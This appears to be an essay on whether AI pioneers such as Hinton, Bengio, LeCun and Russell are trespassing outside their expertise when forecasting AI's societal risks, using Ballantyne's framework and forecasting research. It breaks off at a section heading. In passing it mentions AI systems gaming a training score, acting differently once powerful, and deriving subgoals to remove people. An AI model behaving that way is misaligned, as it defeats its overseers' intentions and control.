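# Epistemic trespassing by AI pioneers on questions of societal risk

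## What epistemic trespassing is, and what the four scientists are expert in

Philosophers use the term epistemic trespassing for when an expert in one field passes confident judgment on questions in another, without the evidence or skills that the experts there have. The problem arises for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, four computer scientists who helped shape modern artificial intelligence, because parliaments, courts and newspapers now ask them what AI will do to jobs, relations between states and human survival. Those are largely questions about society, and it isn't obvious that skill in building learning systems helps much in answering them.

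According to *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he expected a Chernobyl-type event in late 2026 or in 2027. He had in mind an AI-based attack on electricity generation that causes a massive power failure, or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thought society could recover from it and that the shock would make people pay attention.

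Most of Hinton's forecast lies outside the subject that made him famous. His research bears directly on how good AI systems are likely to become at the tasks such an attack needs. It bears much less on whether grid operators could contain the attack, what a week without payments would do to a country, or whether a frightened public would then demand new laws.

### What counts as trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) describes trespassers as people who can judge well in one field but "move to another field where they lack competence ...". His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When studies found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless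 science. Makers of vitamin C tablets funded his promotion of vitamin C and profited from it.

Pauling was a first-rate chemist, but whether vitamin C cures a cold is a question for clinical trials, and he lacked the medical researchers' expertise in that area. Because vitamin C is a chemical, the two subjects are close enough that an expert in one can move into the other without noticing.

Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their competence. He does not object to them investigating those questions. A trespasser may reach the truth by luck, and trespassing isn't evidence against the claim itself. It is evidence about how the person arrived at the claim, so Ballantyne treats it as a reason to lower one's confidence, unless the expert has a good defence, such as having skills that carry over to the new field.

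Some philosophers use the term more broadly. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley count as a trespasser anyone who lacks expertise in a domain and voices an opinion based on their own reading of the evidence, a definition that covers most people who follow the news. They also think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have allowed. Ballantyne's narrower sense is the useful one for Hinton and the others, since they are clearly experts in something.

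### Fields, experts and hybridized questions

Ballantyne uses "field" to mean a set of questions, which can be much smaller than an academic discipline. For example, "How do image-recognition networks fail?" could define one field and "How do electricity grids recover from attack?" another. The borders between fields may be blurry, since researchers in neighboring fields, such as biochemistry and molecular biology, can share some of their questions.

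An expert in a field must have both enough relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts who meet this threshold can still differ in depth, disagree, and be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Ballantyne also treats expertise as relative to a time, which matters in a subject where the evidence changes every few months. Knowing everything there was to know about neural networks in 1990 would not make someone an expert on them now.

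Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it requires the resources of several fields. He gives the example of what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Each group lacks some of the necessary evidence, some of the skill to interpret it, or both. Experts who try to answer such a question using only their own field's tools have usually trespassed on another field, often in good faith.

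"Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is a question of this kind. A machine-learning researcher can study what a system does when asked to find flaws in software, but won't learn from that work whether a utility has manual controls to fall back on, or whether two governments in a crisis would blame each other for a blackout. A political scientist may know a good deal about governments in a crisis but have no idea what next year's AI systems will be able to do.

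*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, interprets Ballantyne's essay as an argument that people should keep to their own fields. It objects that somebody has to draw the boundaries between fields, and that whoever draws them may have an interest in where they fall. Defining a field by its questions only partly answers this objection. It gives no department ownership of the field, but someone must still judge how much evidence is enough.

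The objection is stronger for AI. The forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that there are no real experts on the future course of AI, at least not in the sense that physicists were experts on the atomic bomb or climatologists are on warming. If that is right, Hinton can't be trespassing on the field of the catastrophe experts, because there aren't any. There are still limits to how confident he should be, because the component questions do have experts, on power grids, banking and the behaviour of states, and because Ballantyne's reason for modesty is missing evidence, whichever field it belongs to.

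### Four parts of a forecast

Judging who is qualified to make a forecast is easier once the forecast is divided into parts. The parts used here are what AI systems can do (capability), how they will act (behaviour), how people and institutions react (response) and what harm or benefit results (outcome). This division is the reference's own, not Ballantyne's. Behaviour is the main subject of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems acting as people intend.

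| Part | The question in Hinton's forecast | Fields that study it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can an AI system break into the controls of a power grid or a payment network? | Machine learning, with computer security |
| Behaviour | Will such a system attempt it, on someone's orders or without any? | AI safety |
| Response | Do operators contain the attack? Does the public then demand action? | Economics, political science |
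| Outcome | How long does the failure last, and what does it cost? | Risk analysis, with economics |

Real claims don't always divide so neatly. Hinton's forecast includes response twice, once before the damage and once after it. Governments can also slow capability by regulating it, and funding for computing power is a matter for economists as much as for engineers. Still, many public statements fall mostly into one part. For example, Hinton made a claim about behaviour when he said that an AI system may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

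The arithmetic shows why the division matters. For a disaster to happen, the systems must be capable of causing it, they must act in the harmful way, the human response must fail to stop them, and serious damage must follow. Write C, B, R and O for these four conditions. Then

P(disaster) = P(C) × P(B given C) × P(R given C and B) × P(O given C, B and R).

As an example with invented numbers, a machine-learning expert might know that the first factor, capability, is 0.9 but be able to place each of the other three only between 0.1 and 0.9. The product could then be anywhere from about 0.001 to about 0.66, so the expert's excellent knowledge of capability hardly narrows the answer.

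A confident "no" can rest on the first factor alone, because if the capability is out of reach for the period in question, that factor is zero and the rest don't matter. So a sceptic could in principle settle the question from within machine learning, while an alarmed colleague could not. LeCun is the obvious candidate. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his reassuring forecast, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a dead end. The second claim is about capability and falls within his field. But LeCun left the technology company Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own company, and a verdict on language models can't cover everything that may come after them. To conclude that the risk is zero, he also needs claims about the other factors.

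Ballantyne sees two respectable courses for experts who find that their question is hybridized. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists began to claim that free will is an illusion. Or they can retreat to a narrower question that their own field can answer. One way to retreat is to speak conditionally, for example by saying that if grid operators are as unprepared as their own engineers say, then systems of this kind could cause a blackout. Ballantyne warns that retreating works only if the big question breaks up into smaller ones that a single field can handle, and often it doesn't. The case of computing power shows that even the question of capability only roughly fits within a single field.

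### The four careers

**Hinton** took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978 and is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He works on neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In the 1980s he and David Rumelhart helped popularise backpropagation, a way of calculating how much each connection contributed to an error so that training can correct it. In 2012 he co-authored AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present AI boom. He later worked at Google and left in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to *Geoffrey Hinton*, on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. He shares the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and LeCun, and won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. His first degree, from Cambridge, was in experimental psychology, so he is the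 only one of the four with a degree in a human science, though not in one that studies economies or states.

**Bengio** has a doctorate in computer science from McGill University and is a professor at the Université de Montréal. His formal training outside computing is in engineering. He led the work on the first generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial samples while a second learns to tell them from real ones. He also helped introduce attention to machine translation. This technique weighs which words of a sentence matter most for the next word of its translation, and the design of today's language models grew out of it. Since 2023 he has devoted much of his effort to safety. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory.

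**LeCun** trained as an engineer and took his doctorate in Paris in 1987, then joined Hinton's group as a postdoctoral researcher. At Bell Labs he led the project that trained convolutional networks to read handwritten cheques. These networks scan an image for the same small patterns everywhere in it. Bengio worked on the project with him. LeCun became a professor at New York University in 2003 and head of AI research at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013. At his company, AMI Labs, he is working on "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave. He has no formal training in a social science.

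**Russell** is known for AI theory and a standard textbook, not for neural networks. He wrote the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with Peter Norvig, and universities around the world teach from it. He studies how a machine should decide when it has limited time to compute, how it can reason with probabilities, and how it might infer what people want from their behavior. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. He did not share the Turing Award that the other three won, but he has won the two main research prizes of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. He studied physics at Oxford before earning a doctorate in computer science at Stanford.

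All four, then, meet Ballantyne's threshold on capability in general. Their expertise on the newest systems is less certain. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* gives Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the standing of any deep-learning expert, plus some credit for having backed neural networks when few others did, but ranks them behind the researchers who build the leading models. It adds that they, like nearly everyone, failed to foresee the recent acceleration. That seems fair, if a little ungenerous about their later research. Russell has the longest record on behaviour, since the question of what a machine is trying to achieve has been central to his work for years.

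None of the four has a degree in economics, political science or risk analysis, the fields most relevant to questions of response and outcome. The lack of a degree proves little by itself, because Ballantyne's test is whether someone has the evidence and skill, and Mele acquired enough of both to follow the neuroscience without changing profession. But anyone who wants to rely on one of these scientists about unemployment, for example, needs some other sign that he has acquired that evidence and skill.

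### Standing is not expertise

Prizes are a poor sign of epistemic expertise, which is the ability to answer a field's questions correctly, or at least responsibly. Ballantyne points out that when people call someone an "expert" in a vast discipline, they normally mean that the person has social standing, in the form of credentials that entitle them to pronounce on the subject. Social standing and epistemic expertise often go together, so it's easy to mistake one for the other.

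Hinton's Nobel shows how far a prize can be from its winner's expertise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, recounts that when the committee called, Hinton estimated the odds of a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science winning the physics prize at about one in two million. The prize is genuine, but nobody would consult him about superconductors because of it. Yet it lends weight to what he says about the collapse of societies, a subject far from his research.

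The Greek news site iefimerida, in *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, reports his view that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to stake all of it on the warning. That is a good reason to speak, and it explains the media attention, but it doesn't help a listener judge whether the forecast is right.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has made the same point less sympathetically. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, a figure that Huang called "not grounded on science", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang is right that a scientist's standing doesn't make a claim scientific,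 but this doesn't settle whether Hinton's figure is too high. The same point applies to Huang, who sells the chips on which companies train AI and who, according to Geo.tv, sees virtually no chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. If he is right, that counts against both Huang's near-zero estimate and the precision of Hinton's own 10% to 20%.

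## When an expert may judge outside the field

Hinton might be entitled to a confident view about the collapse of societies, but not because of his prizes. Ballantyne proposes that experts have a reason to be less confident of a claim they accept once they recognize that another field has relevant evidence, or skills for weighing it, that they lack. That reason lapses only if they have a defence, meaning a fact which shows that accepting the claim broke no rule of good judgment.

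Ballantyne does not say how far confidence should fall. Lower confidence in an estimate of a risk also does not mean that the risk is lower. If a computer scientist puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and then realizes how little he knows about governments, he should be less confident in that figure, but the right figure could be higher or lower.

Experts do not always need all the evidence. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test is reliable, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one. Someone forecasting what AI will do to society can't reason this way, because anyone who sees that the question is hybridized has grounds to doubt that one field's tests are enough. The forecaster may lack evidence or skill. A computer scientist may know enough statistics to read a study of layoffs but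 never have read one, or may have read dozens without knowing which ones economists distrust.

### Dismissing the other field

Ballantyne examines three defences and concludes that trespassers can seldom use any of them. The simplest is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. He uses it himself to reject astrologers' claims without learning astrology. Astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he doesn't think their methods reliably establish anything. A trespasser might also argue that the other field's evidence could only support the trespasser's view. That is rarely safe, because when several fields work on a question, the evidence usually points in more than one direction.

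Experts can easily call somebody else's field worthless. Many philosophers outside Ballantyne's speciality have told him that the Gettier problem, a puzzle about when a justified true belief counts as knowledge, is a waste of time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that the astrology example convinces only people who already think astrology is empty. A psychologist could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way, as a bundle of cognitive biases. The objection is fair, and Ballantyne only partly answers it. He requires the trespasser to explain why the other field's resources wouldn't help, which normally takes considerable work.

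Either side of the AI debate could try this defence. An alarmed computer scientist might say that people have never faced machines cleverer than themselves, so what political scientists know about treaties no longer applies. A relaxed one might say that the literature on AI takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens and people cannot reverse it, has no more method than astrology. Each would have to show that the claim is true. The argument from novelty also counts against the computer scientist who makes it, since machine-learning researchers have no data on such machines either. And it gives little support to a forecast like Hinton's power failure, where much depends on how operators restore a grid, which they have done many times.

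Outsiders are sometimes right to dismiss a field's experts. On his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives two examples of groups that he thinks had more standing than their knowledge justified: string theorists, who kept promising to make their theory testable, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, whose advice during and after the financial crisis he thinks was very bad. Many physicists and economists would dispute these verdicts. But the critics he names, Lee Smolin and Paul Krugman, came from neighbouring fields and knew a good deal about what they were rejecting, as this defence requires.

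### Conclusive evidence from one field

An expert could instead claim that evidence from their own field settles the question, whatever other fields might add. Ballantyne replies that someone with a decisive argument needs to explain why people still disagree. Without a good explanation, the argument is probably weaker than it looks.

This test is hard to pass on AI risk, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know much the same evidence about neural networks, and LeCun doesn't share the others' alarm. One of them may have noticed something the others missed, but he would then have to explain why equally well-trained colleagues can look at it and remain unconvinced.

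A forecast of societal risk could rest on machine learning alone only if it were reassuring and backed by a proof that the dangerous capability is unattainable, and nobody has produced such a proof.

### Skills that carry over

Ballantyne expects most trespassers to say that their skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, has questioned what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him lack. The four computer scientists could more plausibly make a similar claim, because they are used to probability, large amounts of data, and systems that behave in ways nobody planned. But even if all these skills carried over, expertise also requires knowing the relevant facts, and a person can have an economist's skills without knowing what happened to wages the last time an industry automated.

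Psychologists have studied transfer since the early twentieth century. Ballantyne begins with an experiment from 1908 that Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated in 1941 with boys at an elementary school in Cincinnati. The boys had to hit a small underwater target with a BB gun. The experimenters randomly divided them into two groups and told one group simply to try. They first taught the other group that light bends at the surface of water, so a submerged object isn't where it appears to be. Later they changed the depth of the target. At the new depth, the boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

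This was near transfer, because only the depth had changed, while the place and purpose stayed the same. Ballantyne takes the distinction between near and far transfer from a 2002 article by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, who compare the old and new settings on features such as subject matter, place, time and purpose. The more the settings differ, the further the transfer, and researchers are often pessimistic about the evidence for far transfer.

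Samuel Wineburg's 1991 study is closer to the case of the AI pioneers, because some of its participants were experts working outside their speciality. As Ballantyne describes it, Wineburg gave high-school seniors and professional historians fragmentary and inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington and asked them to explain what had happened. Only some of the historians specialized in American history. The historians judged each document by asking what its author had been in a position to see and had wanted to achieve. The students relied on their own experience, which led them into error. The specialists in American history did better than the other historians, and the historians as a group did better than the students.

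So experts can keep some of their advantage outside their own field. The historians did because scholars of any period have to decide how far to trust a witness. An AI researcher who forecasts how governments will behave would need an equally useful method that people who study governments also use.

People can also fail to transfer a skill to a task that seems closely related. Ballantyne cites a study of children in Brazil who could calculate correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare because they didn't see that it had the same underlying structure.

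People sometimes apply a skill where it doesn't apply, which psychologists call overzealous transfer. Ballantyne illustrates this with an experiment in which researchers included an odd question among some middle-school students' ordinary mathematics problems: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the students gave a number. One fifth-grader, who had answered 36, told the researchers that you add in problems like this.

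A scientist asked for the percentage chance of human extinction may rely too much on skill with probabilities, because the question looks like one about probability. That skill can't supply missing facts about societies. The figure can still be useful, since others can at least learn from it how worried the scientist is.

These experiments don't prove that the four scientists' skills fail to transfer. Many of the subjects were children or people solving puzzles, and none were scientists forecasting the effects of their own inventions. Smith complains in Noahpinion that Ballantyne offers little evidence on transfer beyond the shooting experiment. He overlooks Wineburg and the other studies, but he is right that how well skills transfer will depend on the pair of fields, and even on the topic.

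Ballantyne concludes only that experts shouldn't assume their skills have transferred to a new field unless they have a track record there or a reason to think that the two fields share a deep structure. If a classically trained pianist claims to play bebop, for example, we should ask for a demonstration. General habits of good thinking don't help much by themselves. It is hard to consider other explanations without knowing the subject well enough to think of any.

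AI researchers' best argument for judging questions outside their field is probably that some of these questions share a deep structure with problems they already study. An AI system trained to raise a score may raise it in ways its engineers did not want, and staff paid to meet a target may likewise meet it in ways their company did not want. Someone who has watched many AI systems do this might well notice it early in a company. But companies also face rivals, laws and employees who object, and judging how much difference these make requires knowledge of companies.

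### When the likeness is false

Mars (2026) argues in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* that resemblances of this kind lead experts into "transitive expert error", which means applying reasoning that is sound in their own field to a problem that looks similar but has different causes. Researchers on transfer have mostly studied why people miss real similarities between problems, whereas Mars examines why experts act on false ones. Mars proposes that experts recognize familiar patterns quickly and that a false match feels exactly like a true one, so nothing prompts them to check. Thinking harder may not help, because they still reason with the concepts of their own field.

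According to Mars, the error is more likely when the two fields share a vocabulary, when other people want an answer at once, and when feedback comes late. All three conditions hold when a newspaper interviews an AI pioneer. "Learning", "agent" and "reward" are technical terms in machine learning and also everyday words about people. The interviewer wants an answer now, and nobody will be able to check a forecast about 2040 for a long time.

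Mars also predicts that experts will do worse than novices in such cases, which is a much bolder claim than Ballantyne's. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the prediction. Wineburg's historians did better than novices outside their speciality, but that result doesn't refute the prediction, because judging old documents is a similar task from one period to the next.

Writers also disagree about why trespassers are so confident. Ballantyne relies on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to notice how little they know. Mars regards the effect as largely a statistical artefact, because people at every level guess that they are nearer the average than they are, which makes poor performers look overconfident and good ones look modest. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) treated the psychology as an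 open question and planned to study how often people trespass and whether they do it out of wisdom or foolishness. The dispute doesn't affect the principle, which concerns what experts lack, not why they fail to notice.

### Ways to speak outside the field

AI researchers can still speak about society, because Ballantyne objects to confident opinions outside one's field, not to investigation. For example, a computer scientist could suggest that AI might cut off a city's power for a week and ask grid engineers to find mistakes in the reasoning. Ballantyne's objection would apply if the computer scientist instead announced that this will happen next year.

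An expert can also fall back on a conditional claim, which Ballantyne counts as part of the expert's own field as long as the expert doesn't claim to know that the condition holds. For example, a computer scientist can say that if economists are right that firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, then translators will lose work to a cheap and accurate translation system. The computer scientist is responsible only for the claim about the system and relies on economists for the premise.

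An expert speaking outside the field has to attach the "if" to the part they don't know. "If AI systems learn to write all software, programmers will lose their jobs" attaches it to capability, which is the computer scientist's own subject, and asserts the economics outright, though the sentence sounds cautious. Even then, software might become so cheap that firms order far more of it and hire people to oversee the work.

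Some questions can't be divided this way, and Ballantyne suspects that we must trespass to answer most of the important ones. He advises never doing so alone. In property law, an easement is a right to cross someone else's land. An expert gains the equivalent by working with a colleague from the other field who tests and criticizes the expert's answer. If a labour economist reviews a computer scientist's forecast of job losses and finds it sensible, the forecast becomes more reasonable, even though the computer scientist still knows little economics.

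Ballantyne leaves two problems with easements unsolved. An outsider may not know whether a colleague is representative of the field, or what to do if that colleague disagrees with other well-qualified experts. A computer scientist who expects mass unemployment can probably find an economist who agrees. That agreement is stronger evidence if the economist was doubtful at first.

### Is the principle too strict?

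Fields overlap, so there is a case for accepting some judgments from experts in neighbouring fields. If an economist's forecast rests on what AI systems could do three years ago, a machine-learning researcher can point this out with authority, and the economist ought to listen. On this view, an expert's authority outside their own field depends on how much the two fields overlap on the question at hand. Machine learning overlaps considerably with computer security, less with labour economics, and very little with the history of arms control.

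That describes how experts work together better than strict boundaries between fields do. It matters less for the AI pioneers, though, because their most quoted forecasts are about wars, mass unemployment and extinction, which overlap little with their own research. Ballantyne could accept most of it, since by his definition an expert who has the necessary evidence and skills isn't trespassing.

Levy and Varley are more generous than Ballantyne about evidence and skills, but they add a requirement that is harder to meet. A justified trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer. They use "deference" to mean taking the opinions and the shape of the debates in a field very seriously and being careful about dissent, which doesn't require obedience. People acquire this know-how through long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it.

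An AI researcher who reads up on automation and unemployment might follow every equation in a paper and still not know that specialists consider its data poor. Wider reading would eventually reveal this, but an economist who has spent a career on the subject could explain it in an afternoon. That may be the best reason to seek an easement.

Another weakness of the principle is that it applies only to experts who recognize that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently never did. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, looks for an account that covers such people and explains why their expertise matters. He argues that trespassing abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. If that is right, it matters a great deal who is listening. Another AI researcher who hears Hinton predict how the public will react to a blackout can discount the prediction,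 but a newspaper reader may not know where Hinton's research ends and his opinions about society begin.

Climate scientists face the same difficulty. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 of them, reports a concern that lay audiences can't tell what lies outside a scientist's expertise and trust scientists to stay within it. One interviewee was troubled by colleagues who move between subjects without saying which ones they know. But the interviewees also found expertise hard to define, and some thought that scientific training might let them speak about neighbouring fields far better than a layperson, though less well than a specialist.

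Experts should therefore at least declare the limits of their expertise, but this may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses in court still trespass when they testify outside their field and merely add that they aren't speaking as experts. Newspaper interviews have looser rules than trials, but readers, like jurors, may forget a disclaimer.

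On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith questions whether anyone should keep outsiders out of a field. He asks why religion should belong to philosophers of religion when clergy and sociologists also have claims to it and Richard Dawkins has made it his main subject for at least a decade. Communities of experts largely decide for themselves who counts as an expert, so a group that knows very little can keep control of a subject. Smith calls this epistemic squatting.

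He also thinks outsiders do a lot of good. In one study he cites, business researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to overcome workers' reluctance to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. That's a good reason to ask outsiders for ideas, but a much weaker reason to believe their forecasts, because a bad idea about safety gear can be harmless if somebody tries it out first.

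The journalist Zeynep Tufekci is a harder case for Ballantyne. She disputed official guidance on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic and, according to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, was right when the epidemiologists were wrong. Yet Smith grants that cranks were spreading harmful claims during the same pandemic. Tufekci and the cranks were both outsiders, so people who heard them at the time needed some other way to tell them apart.

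### Whether AI risk belongs to any field

Smith's worry about squatters is serious here because machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, economists and risk analysts could all claim AI risk as their field, and no group's claim is undisputed. Smith remarks that in chemistry it's fairly easy to tell experts from cranks, since real chemists can predictably make things happen and tell other people how to repeat them.

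By that standard, expertise is easiest to demonstrate on capability, because researchers can run a system and see what it does. They can also run experiments on behaviour, though a system might act differently once it has real power. On response, there is a historical record of how firms and governments have dealt with earlier technologies, though people can dispute how well it applies to AI. There is no record of human extinction, and nobody will ever be able to show a successful demonstration, so expertise in extinction by AI can't be checked as a chemist's can, whether someone claims it to warn or to reassure.

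*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* tries to judge how much weight the pioneers' views deserve when experts are this scarce. It begins with a friend of the author's who doubted the arguments about AI risk until Hinton's warning persuaded him. The post credits Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for backing neural networks early. It gives less weight to two researchers known for less successful methods: Judea Pearl, who takes the risk seriously, and Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't.

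The post's author then withdraws some of this credit. The pioneers chose neural networks because the networks resembled the brain. The author thinks this resemblance is probably not why they work, and that backpropagation has little in common with how brains learn. Being right for the wrong reason is weak evidence that someone will be right next time. One reader replied that the pioneers had copied the brain because it was so capable and had ended up with capable machines, so their intuition can't have been all that bad.

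The post gives the three more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but less than experts in mature sciences deserve on their own subjects. The friend changed his mind too sharply, but this was understandable because he was used to experts in mature sciences.

That is sensible as a rule of thumb, but it gives each person's opinion the same weight on every question. Hinton's early backing of neural networks showed good judgment about capability, which is some reason to listen to him about what the next systems will do, but almost no reason to believe him about how long a country can manage without payments. A shortage of better experts doesn't change that, because even the best one available may be unreliable on the question.

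### Four questions for a forecast

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five things that a novice could look at when experts disagree: who argues better, how many other experts agree with each side, what people qualified to assess experts think, what interests and biases each side has, and how good its track record is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are relevant but doubts that novices can use them to settle a dispute. A practised debater can argue better than a genuine expert. Agreement counts for less when experts merely follow one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell how much following is healthy.

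The AI pioneers illustrate his point. Hinton and Bengio have both warned about AI, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they reached this view independently or it spread between colleagues. LeCun worked in Hinton's group and disagrees with him, so their common background can't fully explain the pioneers' views.

Levy also gives a plain example of trespassing: a scientist who can assess claims about how viruses evolve usually can't say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. A listener can see that these are different questions without understanding viruses. Four questions use that more modest ability. They help a listener avoid trusting an expert on everything because of expertise in one thing, though they can't settle who is right about AI.

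1. Which part of the forecast is the expert claiming to know: capability, behaviour, response or outcome? A single sentence can contain claims about all four.
2. What is the evidence? An experiment on a current system is evidence about capability or behaviour. For claims about response or outcome, the expert needs evidence from the people who study those things, or should say openly that the claim is a guess.
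3. What is the expert's record on questions of this kind? The best record is a list of earlier forecasts, definite and dated, that anyone can compare with what happened. Success in designing neural networks is a record of something else.
4. Who has checked the forecast? Specialists from the other fields involved can give the expert something like an easement, especially if they were free to disagree and began with doubts. Other computer scientists can check only the computer science.

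## How well experts forecast

Experts who judge questions outside their field could meet Ballantyne's demand for a demonstration with a good forecasting record. Psychologists have collected forecasting records since the 1980s, at first from people who study politics and more recently from people who study AI. Experts in these studies forecast poorly, though not as poorly as popular summaries suggest. Very little of this research covers people who build AI systems.

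### Scoring a forecast

Researchers can score a forecast only if it gives a probability, a date and an outcome that nobody can argue about afterwards. With enough such forecasts, they can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about seven times in ten.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Forecasting tournaments therefore use the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts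 as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a change of government, 70% to a rail strike and 20% to a bank failure, and only the change of government happens. The score is

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.18.

Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of this forecaster's penalty comes from the strike, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight. Scores from different tournaments aren't comparable, because questions vary in difficulty and some organisers use a formula that doubles every score.

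It takes many forecasts to judge how well someone forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, two will happen on average, but there is about a one in eight chance that none will (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Forecasts of extinction are even harder to judge, because they can be scored only if humanity survives, and the scores then hardly differ. If one person puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.4%, their Brier scores (squared errors) would be 0.0009 and 0.000016.

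### Political experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert forecasts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Canada would break up. For most questions, the experts divided 100% among three possibilities: no change, more of something, or less of it.

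Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with simple rules. One rule gave each possibility the same probability, and another assumed that the recent trend would continue. The experts did little better than the first rule and did not clearly beat the second on any subject. Formal statistical models did better than the experts.

His most relevant result for epistemic trespassing is that experts were about as accurate outside their speciality as inside it. For example, a specialist on the Soviet Union did no better on Soviet questions than a well-read specialist on another region. This is a reason for specialists, as well as outsiders, to be less confident in their forecasts, but it isn't a reason to trust an outsider's forecast more.

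Tetlock's experts easily beat undergraduates who had read short briefings, so his study did not show that knowledge is worthless, although people often retell it as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and the more famous experts tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock asked about politics and economics, mostly a few years ahead, so we can't infer from the study how well computer scientists forecast progress in computing.

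Tetlock and his colleagues later entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate ones superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* reports that the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146, against 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. The paper also cautions that superforecasters are a tiny share of the volunteers, and that tournament questions are much tidier than most real problems.

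In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found that the evidence for superforecasters beating experts is weaker than its reputation. Enthusiasts often cite a 30% advantage over intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. That figure compares volunteer forecasters' predictions, pooled by an elaborate method, with prices on an internal market where the analysts traded predictions. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of the gap may come from the pooling. Leech and Yagudin don't show that experts are better either. They found few studies that gave both groups the same questions under the same conditions.

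Expertise seems to help with some long-range questions but not others, which is close to what Ballantyne says about fields. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy on borders also fell faster with time. One plausible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can read, whereas a border can move after a sudden political collapse.

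### Stable patterns and prompt feedback

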